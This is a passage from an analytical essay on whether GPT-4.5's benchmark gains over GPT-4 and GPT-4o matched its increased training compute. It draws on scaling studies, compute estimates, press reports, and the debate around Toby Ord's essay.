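The result is also very sensitive to GPT-4.5's exact score. With a ceiling of 94%, one more point would raise its share from 43% to 63%, and prompting the model differently could easily change its score by that much. The MMLU results suggest a shortfall, but by 2025 scores were too close to the ceiling to measure one.

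Some people defend GPT-4.5 by saying that it scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench. That ratio depends heavily on how close to zero GPT-4's score was. Going from 1% to 10% and going from 4% to 40% are both tenfold improvements, but the second means solving four times as many additional problems.

The comparison also involves different tests and tools. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, 17 months after GPT-4, and the very low scores that people quote for GPT-4 come from the original, unchecked set of problems. In those early tests, a model typically received some of the code and had one attempt to write a fix. Later tools let a model search the code, edit files, run tests and try again. Ho and colleagues note that many such tools exist for SWE-bench Verified, and that benchmark scores often depend heavily on the tools and on how much computation the model may use to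 answer.

They also found that a model's general capability doesn't predict its SWE-bench Verified score well. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than expected and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, perhaps because Anthropic focuses more on coding. Even a tenfold improvement on the same problems with the same tools could therefore come largely from post-training for code. As it stands, the claim is weak evidence that GPT-4.5's extra pretraining improved its performance.

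## Gains over GPT-4o on knowledge and reasoning tests

Most people who tried GPT-4.5 compared it with GPT-4o, which they were already using in ChatGPT. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every academic test in OpenAI's launch results, and its gain on science questions was about as large as a ninefold increase in training compute usually brings. Outsiders can't tell whether compute increased ninefold, because estimates of GPT-4o's compute differ by a factor of ten.

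Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o is a good guide to what users gained by switching. OpenAI reported both sets of scores, so differences between testers matter less than in the comparison with GPT-4. Both models' training text ends in October 2023, so GPT-4.5 had no advantage from newer text. But the comparison is a poorer guide to the effect of scale, because the models also differ in post-training and probably in how OpenAI divided their compute between parameters and text.

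### OpenAI's launch scores

The table gives the scores from OpenAI's launch announcement, with gains in percentage points and in log-odds. A gain of 1.0 in log-odds multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7, whatever the starting score.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 24.3 | 0.99 | thousands |
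| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 17.8 | 0.77 | 198 |
| MMMLU (MMLU in other languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 3.6 | 0.26 | thousands |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 27.4 | 1.73 | probably 30 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 7.3 | 0.32 | 477 |

The AIME gain is the largest and the least certain. The contest has two papers of 15 problems each year, and 36.7% matches 11 out of 30, so OpenAI probably used both. GPT-4o's 9.3% is 2.8 out of 30, presumably an average over repeated attempts, so GPT-4.5 solved about eight more problems. Solving three fewer would have reduced its gain in log-odds to 1.3, and solving three more would have raised it to 2.1.

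The gains on the other two small tests are more certain. GPT-4.5 answered about 35 more GPQA questions than GPT-4o, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points on the gain. It also solved about 35 more SWE-bench software problems, a gain of 7.3 points with a margin of about 6, so the gain is probably real but could be very small. According to its safety report, OpenAI ran only the 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems that it had validated on its own systems.

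The safety report also shows a larger gain in factual recall than any in the launch announcement. On PersonQA, an OpenAI test of publicly available facts about people, GPT-4o answered 28% of questions correctly and GPT-4.5 answered 78%, a gain of 2.2 in log-odds. Part of this gain came from GPT-4.5 answering more of the questions. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, GPT-4o left about 20% unanswered and GPT-4.5 only 3%. Accuracy on the questions each model attempted still rose from 35% to 80%.

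Counting both right and wrong answers, GPT-4o answered 100% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-4.5 answered 99.6%, so none of GPT-4.5's gain came from attempting more questions.

Outsiders also found GPT-4.5 better than GPT-4o in quick tests. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, tested an early version for a week. According to the safety report, METR's results fell between those of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, and GPT-4.5 could complete tasks of about 30 minutes half the time. METR used software optimised for o1, which may have disadvantaged GPT-4.5. Another independent tester found GPT-4.5 better than GPT-4o on all four of his benchmarks, which covered invented facts, creative writing, generalising from examples and a word puzzle. He also thought that without reasoning models, people would have been talking about a slowdown in AI.

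### Whether only knowledge improved

GPT-4.5's launch scores improved on GPT-4o's in reasoning as well as knowledge, contradicting the common summary that it knew more but reasoned no better. Mathematics had the largest gain in log-odds in the table, and GPQA, which requires reasoning as well as specialist facts, had the third largest. Adjusting the GPQA scores for the 25% that a model would get by guessing raises the gain from 0.77 to 0.97, almost the same as the gain on SimpleQA.

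The two tests with small gains don't fit the summary either. SWE-bench Verified mainly tests reasoning, but MMMLU is usually counted as a knowledge test. MMMLU is MMLU professionally translated into 14 languages, and its score is the average across them. On the English version, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o only from 88.7% to 89.6%.

MMLU also depends less on recall than people often assume. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its reasoning models on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. If o1 started from GPT-4o, it had no more pretraining than GPT-4o. Yet o1 beat GPT-4.5 on MMLU in English, where it scored 92.3%, and in all 14 other languages. GPT-4.5 did better on PersonQA, scoring 78% to o1's 55%. Reasoning helps a model eliminate wrong options in a multiple-choice question, but it helps much less when the model has to recall an obscure fact.

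GPT-4.5's gains on MMLU were larger in languages with less text on the internet. In Yoruba it scored 68.2%, up from GPT-4o's 62.1%, a gain of 0.27 in log-odds, compared with 0.09 in English. This would be expected if larger models learn more from text that is rare in their training data, though the English score was also closer to its ceiling.

The summary is more accurate if GPT-4.5 is compared with reasoning models. The small reasoning model o3-mini, on its high setting, scored 79.7% on GPQA and 61.0% on SWE-bench Verified, both well above GPT-4.5's scores. But GPT-4.5 did better on SWE-Lancer, scoring 32.6% against 23.3% for GPT-4o and 10.8% for o3-mini. SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance software jobs, some of which involve writing code and others choosing between proposed solutions. So GPT-4.5 reasoned better than GPT-4o, but people who had already used o1 or o3-mini had seen better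 reasoning on most problems where reasoning matters.

### Why factual recall follows size

A model can solve an algebra problem by applying general rules, but it can only give the year a particular museum opened if training stored that fact in its parameters. Each parameter holds a limited amount of information, 2 to 4 bits by the estimates cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), so a model with more parameters has room for more obscure facts.

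Li, of the company Pine AI, wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and used them to test 201 models. Among 93 open models of known size, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better than the number active for each token. This makes sense if training spreads facts across all the experts.

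Li also found that newer models know little more than older ones of the same size. At a fixed size, accuracy on Li's questions rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Published SimpleQA scores rose by 0.03 points a month, though Li had just ten models for that comparison. GPQA scores, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a month.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, nine and a half months before GPT-4.5. At Li's rates, better methods alone would have added about 19 points to a GPQA score over that time, as much as GPT-4.5 gained, but less than one point to a SimpleQA score. The GPQA rate is probably too high for GPT-4.5, because Li's sample includes reasoning models. Even so, the SimpleQA gain is much better evidence than the GPQA gain of the effect of a larger model.

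Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar relationship with a different kind of question. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields to subjects with fewer than 50 publications, and used software to check whether the references were real. For 16 models with known sizes, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

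P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of publications on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training text. σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The formula explains 60% of the variation across four families of models, and between 74% and 94% within each family. In three of the families, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by 0.22 to 0.24.

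To explain the curve, the researchers propose that a network stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts interfere with one another. Under this explanation, repeating a fact in the training text strengthens its trace, and a larger network reduces the interference. The data fit this explanation, but the researchers say other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

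A third study, *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), examines how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training text. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, performance on factual questions benefited more from larger models, while performance on code, the study's stand-in for reasoning, benefited more from extra text. At the smallest scale tested, this difference remained when the proportions of factual text and code were varied. GPT-4.5 used about 90,000 times as much compute as the study's largest budget, so the result may not hold at that scale. But it suggests that GPT-4.5 should have improved more on facts than on reasoning if OpenAI spent much of the extra compute on parameters.

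It is harder to tell whether GPT-4.5 gained as much recall as its size predicts, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o has about an eighth of GPT-4's parameters, so even if GPT-4.5 were only as large as GPT-4, it would have about eight times as many parameters as GPT-4o. Li's average rate would then predict a gain of 14 points, and the rate for moderately obscure questions, where accuracy rises fastest, would predict 27. If GPT-4.5 has five times GPT-4's parameters, as Lambert guessed, the predictions are 25 and 48 points. The observed gain on SimpleQA was 24 points, which is within the first range and just below the second. This check is rough because SimpleQA may not follow Li's rates, but it gives no sign that the gain was too large for the model's size.

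### Why a small model did better at mathematics

On the AIME, o3-mini scored 87.3% and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, although GPT-4.5 had far more pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o mini, the presumed starting point for o3-mini, took 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and it allows at most another 30% for reasoning training. That puts o3-mini at no more than 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The midpoint of the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5 is 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 20 times as much. OpenAI also charged far less per token for o3-mini, though a reasoning model writes many more tokens for each answer.

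Contest mathematics suits a small reasoning model because the problems require few facts but many correct steps. A model that knows school algebra, geometry and number theory has most of the knowledge it needs. Reinforcement learning can then train it to try an approach, check the result and start again if something is wrong. Each AIME problem has a single whole-number answer, so a program can mark every attempt and training doesn't need human graders.

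Reasoning training can't supply missing facts. On SimpleQA, o3-mini answered 80.3% of the questions wrong, which a blogger called "shocking" in *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement*. But reasoning does help a model recall facts it half remembers. The larger o1 scored 47%, so if it was built on GPT-4o, reasoning training closed about a third of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode and found that reasoning raised factual accuracy by 2.3 points on average but didn't help with the most obscure questions.

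The AIME result is therefore strong evidence that reasoning training took less compute than pretraining to improve mathematical performance, but it only weakly indicates whether GPT-4.5 improved less than its extra training compute predicted.

### GPT-4o's training compute

Whether GPT-4.5's gains over GPT-4o were on trend depends on how much more compute it used. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's training took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10th to 90th percentile). Its survey of large models gives a single figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI inferred this from GPT-4o's test scores. Like GPT-4.5's imputed figure, it therefore can't be used to check whether test scores rose as much as compute predicted.

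One participant in an online discussion of GPT-4.5's release argued that GPT-4o was trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP. He wrote that Microsoft had more than 150,000 H100s by the end of 2023, and that 32,000 of them running for three months at 40% utilisation would perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $140 million, which he considered reasonable for the model that would power ChatGPT for another year.

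GPT-4o could have been trained with 10²⁶ FLOP even though its low price suggests only about 100 billion active parameters, roughly a third of the number that would minimize loss with that much compute. OpenAI could have deliberately "overtrained" it, which means training a smaller model on more text than would minimize loss. The participant estimated that this would waste about half the compute but still pay for itself, because a smaller model costs less to run.

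A critic in the same discussion found this implausible. He argued that heavy overtraining is common for very small models such as Llama 3 8B because they are cheap to train. OpenAI was short of chips, so time on a large cluster was probably worth more to it than the market price. He thought better post-training and other improvements more naturally explained GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4. He also objected to inferring a model's compute from the budget its developer might have had.

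The critic also found an error in the argument. The participant had first suggested that GPT-4o might have processed up to 65 trillion tokens, but with 100 billion active parameters that takes only 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁶ would take more than 160 trillion tokens. The participant corrected his figure to about 150 trillion and suggested that OpenAI could have used 30 trillion different tokens five times each. GPT-4 reportedly used 13 trillion tokens.

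The critic has the better case, because the argument for 10²⁶ FLOP shows that OpenAI could have afforded such a run but offers little evidence that it did one. Epoch's range is more believable, with 10²⁶ as a possible but unlikely upper limit.

The next table shows how much this matters for GPQA, assuming GPT-4.5 used 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It uses two versions of the trend. The first is a straight line that rises 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the rate Denain (2025) reported for Epoch AI in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*. The second is an S-shaped curve that has the same slope at a score of 40% but is steeper around GPT-4o's score.

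| GPT-4o's compute (FLOP) | Basis | GPT-4.5's multiple | Predicted gain, straight line | Predicted gain, S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, low | 26 | 17 points | 25 points |
| 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, geometric midpoint | 12 | 13 points | 20 points |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, high | 5 | 9 points | 13 points |
| 1 × 10²⁶ | Online discussion | 2.6 | 5 points | 8 points |

GPT-4.5 gained 18 points, more than the straight line predicts in any row. On the S-shaped curve, that gain corresponds to about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Assuming 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 instead would lower each straight-line prediction by about one point. Sampling error alone is about 9 points either way, so the result is consistent with every row within Epoch's range on at least one of the two trends.

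The result is almost the same on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where GPT-4.5 scored 8.8 points above GPT-4o. Ho and colleagues found that Llama models gained about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, GPT-4.5 improved as if it had about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Both results would be on trend if GPT-4o used about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the middle of Epoch's range.

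If GPT-4o's training used 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-4.5 gained two or three times as much on GPQA as its extra compute predicted. A higher estimate of GPT-4o's training compute makes GPT-4.5's gain look larger relative to its extra compute.

### The effect of post-training

The predictions in the table treat compute as the only difference between the two models, but OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4o that it could improve a model substantially by other means. In Epoch's own tests, GPT-4o scored 16 points higher on GPQA Diamond than the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On Li's factual questions, GPT-4o scored slightly lower than GPT-4 (65.4% against 68.6%), though more frequent refusals may explain some of that fall, as Li suggests for several newer models. GPT-4o knew no more than GPT-4 but answered many more science questions correctly, so the gain probably came from better data and training methods.

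Some people also suspect that GPT-4o was trained on the outputs of a larger model, a technique called distillation, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If it was, GPT-4o's own training compute understates the total compute that contributed to its performance, and GPT-4.5 had to beat a model that had already benefited from a larger training run.

GPT-4.5 had advantages of its own, including new post-training techniques that used data from smaller models. OpenAI says these techniques improved conversation and the grasp of nuance, and doesn't mention mathematics. But if the smaller models included reasoning models, their worked solutions could have raised the AIME score independently of pretraining. The first version of the safety report says that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". Read literally, this means OpenAI needed less than a tenth of the compute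 for the same result, though it may loosely refer to the tenfold increase in compute.

The report gives GPT-4.5's scores before and after OpenAI added safety measures. On tasks such as setting up a server to run another language model, the earlier version scored 25% and the later one 40%. On SWE-bench Verified, they scored 35% and 38%. If both versions came from the same pretraining run, as seems likely, changes made after pretraining raised the first score by 15 points, almost as much as GPT-4.5's whole gain over GPT-4o on GPQA.

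GPT-4.5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a test of recall, and neither better post-training methods nor a greater willingness to answer explains much of that gain. On some other tests the difference was small. If OpenAI applied everything it had learned from improving GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, that small difference is arguably all that the extra pretraining produced on those tests. The safety report supports this assumption, since it describes similar methods for both models. It would also be odd for OpenAI to release its largest model before finishing its post-training.

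A clean test would compare base models, before any post-training. OpenAI would need to train models of several sizes with the same methods and mix of text, give them identical questions with a few worked examples, and see whether the score of GPT-4.5's base model falls on the curve fitted to the smaller models' scores. Roberts and colleagues measured the probability that each of their models assigned to the correct answer, which works even for a model that can't follow instructions. The same method could be used for SimpleQA or GPQA. A second comparison, with identical post-training for every model, would show how much of the gain reaches users. Outsiders can't run either test on GPT-4.5 because OpenAI never released its base model.

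## Whether OpenAI's own disappointment shows a shortfall

OpenAI has the base models and loss curves that outsiders lack, so its reaction to GPT-4.5 might reveal how well the model did. Before the release, the press reported that staff were disappointed. Soon after it, OpenAI stopped offering the model to developers, and it probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. This is good evidence that GPT-4.5 wasn't worth its cost to OpenAI, but weak evidence that it improved less than its training compute predicted.

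### The Orion reports

OpenAI called GPT-4.5 Orion internally. In November 2024 The Information reported that the GPT models were improving more slowly and that OpenAI was changing its strategy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, The Information's sources described Orion's improvement over GPT-4 as notably smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. They thought Orion was better at language but not reliably better at programming.

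Bloomberg reported the same month that Orion had missed OpenAI's desired performance (NDTV ran the article as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*). Its two sources said that in late summer the model did badly on coding questions it hadn't been trained on, and that people didn't consider it as big a step up from OpenAI's existing models as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. In December the Wall Street Journal reported that there had been at least two large training runs, each costing about half a billion dollars in computing, and that the results fell short of researchers' hopes each time (Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes the article at length).

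These reports compare Orion with three different things. The Information's sources compared its improvement over GPT-4 with the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, while Orion used only ten times as much as GPT-4. Orion should therefore have improved less, so the sources' comparison is not evidence of a shortfall.

Bloomberg's comparison is more useful because the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 probably took a seven- or eightfold increase in compute. But its sources compared Orion with the models OpenAI already had in autumn 2024, which were much better than the original GPT-4. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o was somewhat smaller than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 Turbo, so Bloomberg's sources were probably right. Still, GPT-4.5's gain was about as large as a ninefold increase in compute usually brings.

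The Wall Street Journal's sources compared Orion with researchers' high hopes. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5. By the company's convention, GPT-5 would have had a hundredfold increase in compute, but Orion got about a tenfold increase. Sharmake, a commenter in an online discussion of AI scaling, blames "broken compute promises" for most of the disappointment.

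A problem with this explanation is that OpenAI's researchers knew how much compute they were using and still hoped for more than they got. Perhaps they expected two years of better methods to make up some of the difference. If so, their disappointment is some evidence that GPT-4.5 fell short of the trend for effective compute, even if it matched the trend for compute alone.

Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) adds that Orion reached GPT-4's level after only 20% of its training, and concludes that the other 80% was unlikely to help much. That doesn't follow, because going from 20% to 100% of a training run is a fivefold increase in compute, which is 70% of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

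The 20% figure is also close to what a scaling law predicts. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, split in the best way between parameters and text, should match GPT-4's loss about 14% of the way through training. Orion reached GPT-4's level a little later than that, though better methods should have made it earlier. But a model partway through training usually performs worse than its compute so far would suggest, because the training program is still making large adjustments to the parameters. "GPT-4 level" is too vague to support a firmer conclusion.

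All these reports describe an unfinished model. Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI finished the initial training in September, so the coding tests in late summer probably used a version still in training. Post-training was still under way in November. At release, GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on both coding tests for which OpenAI published scores, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Lancer, though its advantage on SWE-bench Verified was modest.

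An anonymous source told Bloomberg that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had done better than the older version on evaluations, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and cost. This is the most telling remark in the article because, unlike the remarks about Orion, it compares a model's performance with what its size predicted. Three people also told Bloomberg that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Disappointment at three companies at once is harder to blame on mistakes in one training run. Still, the claim about Opus rests on one source, and nobody has published the expected scores.

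### The deleted sentence and the comparison with Claude

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-4.5 at first included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". This could have been true even if the extra pretraining had worked exactly as planned, because "frontier" compares a model with the best available, and o1 and o3-mini already beat GPT-4.5 on many tests. In a safety report, the sentence may also have meant only that the model had no dangerous new abilities. Still, people have read it as an admission, and a company seldom plays down its own product on launch day. OpenAI later deleted the sentence, and Kahn found no clear reason why.

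More specifically, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (a nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and that this was "a big disaster" for the company. He is a careful analyst with no obvious stake in the matter, but he doesn't work at OpenAI and was saying what he believes its staff thought.

If he is right, their disappointment is understandable. Claude probably took about a tenth of GPT-4.5's training compute, and coding is one of the main things companies pay for. Epoch AI says Anthropic's lead in coding threatened OpenAI's revenue. But a rival's smaller model can be better at coding because the rival has better methods or concentrates on code, so losing to Claude wouldn't mean that a tenfold increase in compute had helped less than usual.

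### Mark Chen's claim

Mark Chen gave the opposite account on launch day. He told Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 "really is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm", and that it performed as OpenAI had projected from its earlier models. He also rejected the suggestion that the run had been unusually troubled. He said OpenAI often stops a training run, examines it and restarts it, and had done so with GPT-4 and the o-series.

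Chen had an obvious interest in saying this. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's $157 billion valuation depended largely on Sam Altman's prediction that GPT-5 would be a significant leap. If Chen had said on launch day that larger models no longer brought worthwhile gains, he would have damaged the company.

He was also imprecise about a number that outsiders can check. He said that people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o almost 70% of the time for productivity and knowledge work, but the highest figure in OpenAI's launch announcement was 63%. His description of scaling included better algorithms and more data as well as compute, so a model could meet projections based on all three and still gain less from compute alone than earlier models had.

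The anonymous sources may have had interests too. Unhappy employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. The Journal counted more than two dozen executives, researchers and longtime staff who left OpenAI in 2024. The reports agree with one another, but the outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

Chen's account and the leaks are compatible. The complaints that reached the press were mostly about coding, cost and the size of the improvement over older models, while Chen was comparing the model with a projection, most likely of its loss. OpenAI could settle whether the model met that projection by publishing the projection and the date staff made it.

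### The exchange under Toby Ord's essay

The best argument from OpenAI's behaviour comes from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argued that reinforcement learning (RL) needs enormous increases in compute to keep improving language models. He took it as given that the growth of pretraining had already stalled. Noah Birnbaum challenged this assumption in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum by quoting Vladimir Nesov, who had written before GPT-5 came out that GPT-4.5 was very impressive compared with the original GPT-4. Nesov thought it looked useless only beside more recent models, some of which had plausibly used several times GPT-4's compute.

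Ord replied that he didn't believe this and didn't think OpenAI did either. He pointed to the leaks, the quiet launch and how quickly the company shelved the model. Everyone agrees that OpenAI had improved GPT-4 a great deal through post-training. Ord argued that either OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 the same treatment, in which case the tenfold increase in compute added very little, or it must have thought its most expensive model wasn't good enough to be worth the effort. He applied the same argument to reasoning, writing that if a larger model was too slow or expensive to turn into a reasoning model, that was itself a big flaw in making models larger.

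A user called Peter replied to him that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, but this is weak evidence because early tests of GPT-4 used different problems and tools. Peter's better argument was that OpenAI had found large gains from reinforcement learning on smaller models and had hardly begun to scale it up, so it was the obvious thing to spend more on, even if pretraining was working as well as ever.

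OpenAI did part of the post-training on GPT-4.5, whereas Ord's dilemma rests on OpenAI having done either all of it or none. Bloomberg's sources described months of ordinary post-training, but OpenAI did not train the model to reason at length before answering.

Ord's "if so" therefore applies to ordinary post-training, and the question is whether the extra compute really added little. GPT-4.5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o on SimpleQA and 18 points higher on GPQA, which are not small gains. GPT-4o had probably used more compute than GPT-4, so the increase in compute from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 may have been less than tenfold.

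Ord asks why OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 reasoning training, and there are possible explanations other than a bad model. Epoch AI thinks the new methods weren't mature enough to use on a model that size. Reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt huge numbers of problems, which is slow and expensive when the model is large. Developers also need many trial runs to get it right, and OpenAI was short of time and chips.

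Nesov suggests a more specific obstacle, the memory needed to run the model. He guesses that GPT-4.5 had about 7 trillion parameters, which would take up 7 terabytes at one byte each. The best widely available eight-chip Nvidia servers held 1.5 terabytes, so each running copy would have needed at least five of them, which would have made long chains of thought impractical. Newer racks hold 13.7 terabytes, but they only started to arrive in large numbers in mid-2025. If Nesov is right about the size, OpenAI had a good reason to wait for them even if it thought highly of the model. Ord can fairly reply that this is still a drawback of making models larger, but it doesn't show how much better GPT-4.5 was.

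### On trend and still a bad buy

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training cuts the pretraining compute a model needs by a factor of ten, which lets us test Peter's reply in dollars. As an illustration, Epoch compares a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train with an equally capable one that costs $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train.

Suppose a company wants to improve a model that cost $20 million to train. Pretraining a new model with ten times the compute would cost $200 million. Training the existing model to reason would cost about $2 million and produce the same gain on tests where reasoning helps. The company would therefore choose reasoning training even if the larger model would match the scaling trend.

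The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. For each test, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reached a reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of that model's probable base model. For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the ratio was about nine. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a range of 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

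The estimate is rough because the researchers had few models to work with and had to guess which model each reasoning model was built on. They also left out other improvements in methods, which could make the estimate too low. About a tenth of the tests they examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning. They found little improvement in creative fiction or in guessing where a photograph was taken, so reasoning helped most in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

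Reasoning also moves some of the cost from training to use. In the Claude comparison, roughly half of the gain came from longer reasoning when answering, which multiplied the length of the model's output by 10 to 20. GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much per token as GPT-4o, so a version of GPT-4o that wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens at the old price would have cost about as much per answer as GPT-4.5. The saving in training therefore didn't make every answer cheaper, though the smaller model can skip the long reasoning when a question is easy.

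Ord's own figures support Peter's argument even more strongly. He estimates that by October 2025 developers had increased the compute for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started with so little. He also estimates that this millionfold increase improves a model about as much as a GPT generation, which would take a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. If both estimates are right, OpenAI could have had a generation's improvement by at most doubling its training costs instead of multiplying them by a hundred. Its choice of the cheaper method is therefore almost no evidence about whether pretraining was still on trend.

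Ord points out that reinforcement learning could not keep improving models for so little extra compute. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5 and, by his conversion, would bring only a sixth of a generation of improvement. Using the same extra compute to scale pretraining tenfold should bring half a generation, if pretraining still works as it used to.

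OpenAI's later choices can therefore provide some evidence. Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but would have to wait until the returns to reasoning fell. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI went back to much larger pretraining runs once reinforcement learning had become expensive, that would suggest it still expected good returns from them. If it had plenty of chips and still kept its models small, Ord's reading of its behaviour would be much more plausible. But high running costs could also keep models small, so even that wouldn't be decisive.

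Epoch's estimate can't show that GPT-4.5 was on trend, because it converts reasoning gains into compute by assuming that the past relationship between pretraining compute and scores still holds. If larger models had started to gain less from each tenfold increase in compute, matching a reasoning model by pretraining alone would take even more compute than Epoch calculated, and OpenAI would have had an even stronger reason to prefer reasoning. Its decision makes sense whether or not GPT-4.5 was on trend, so it is weak evidence of a shortfall.

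### Whether the added text taught anything useful

Ord later made an argument that doesn't depend on OpenAI's behaviour. He said he had no reason to think that loss had departed from its trend, but he thought each tenfold increase in compute now brought less real-world benefit. He imagined a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its loss would keep falling as it trained on more rhymes, but it wouldn't become any more capable. He argued that models at GPT-4's level have already trained on most of the books ever written, so adding more Reddit comments shouldn't help much.

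Press reports somewhat support his premise about text. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers partly blamed the slowdown on a shortage of good training data, since the company had already used most public text. OpenAI trained Orion partly on text from GPT-4 and o1, and one employee worried that it would resemble those older models.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was also paying people to write code and solve mathematics problems for Orion to learn from. People can't write enough text this way for pretraining. A thousand people each writing 5,000 words a day would produce nearly 7 million tokens a day, at about four tokens for every three words. They would need about five months to write a billion tokens and more than 5,000 years to write the 13 trillion that GPT-4 reportedly used. Small amounts of such material can still be valuable, especially in post-training.

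In Ord's example, the nursery rhymes lower the model's average error only if the text used to measure loss includes nursery rhymes. If loss were measured on computer code instead, the same model would soon stop improving. OpenAI's staff say they prefer to measure loss on the company's private code, so if GPT-4.5 was on trend by that measure, its extra training taught it something about code. This only partly answers Ord, because predicting the next token of a program is easier than solving a new programming problem, and Bloomberg's sources said that Orion was weak at new problems.

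His example also leaves out the model's size. Much of the extra compute probably went into a larger network, which can learn more from the same books. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the added parameters alone would provide most of the predicted fall in loss. A larger network should be especially good at learning facts that appear only a few times in the text, and GPT-4.5 did improve a great deal on obscure facts. But rare facts may be less useful to most users than the grammar and common knowledge that earlier models learned, so usefulness could grow more slowly even if all the new text had some value.

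Peter objected that loss and usefulness can't be separated so sharply, since a model has to represent the world to some extent to predict text about it. That is a good reason to expect some benefit from every fall in loss, but the latest fall may still have been less useful than the one before.

Ord's evidence that usefulness has declined is fairly thin. He said the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 seemed to involve climbing about half of one benchmark, which was slower than he expected. GPQA Diamond fits that description, since the score rose from 33% to 71%, about half the distance between guessing and a perfect score. But GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 covered only about a fifth of the same range on MMLU, and people thought GPT-4 was a great advance. The tests are too different to compare fairly, but half a benchmark isn't obviously a small gain.

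He also remembered that people inside and outside OpenAI were "losing their minds" about GPT-4, and saw nothing like it for GPT-4.5. The reactions did differ, and he is right that people who deny a slowdown need evidence as much as those who assert one. But GPT-4.5 followed two years of steadily better models, which would have weakened the reaction to any release. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4.5's gain over the original GPT-4 was about as large as GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 Turbo.

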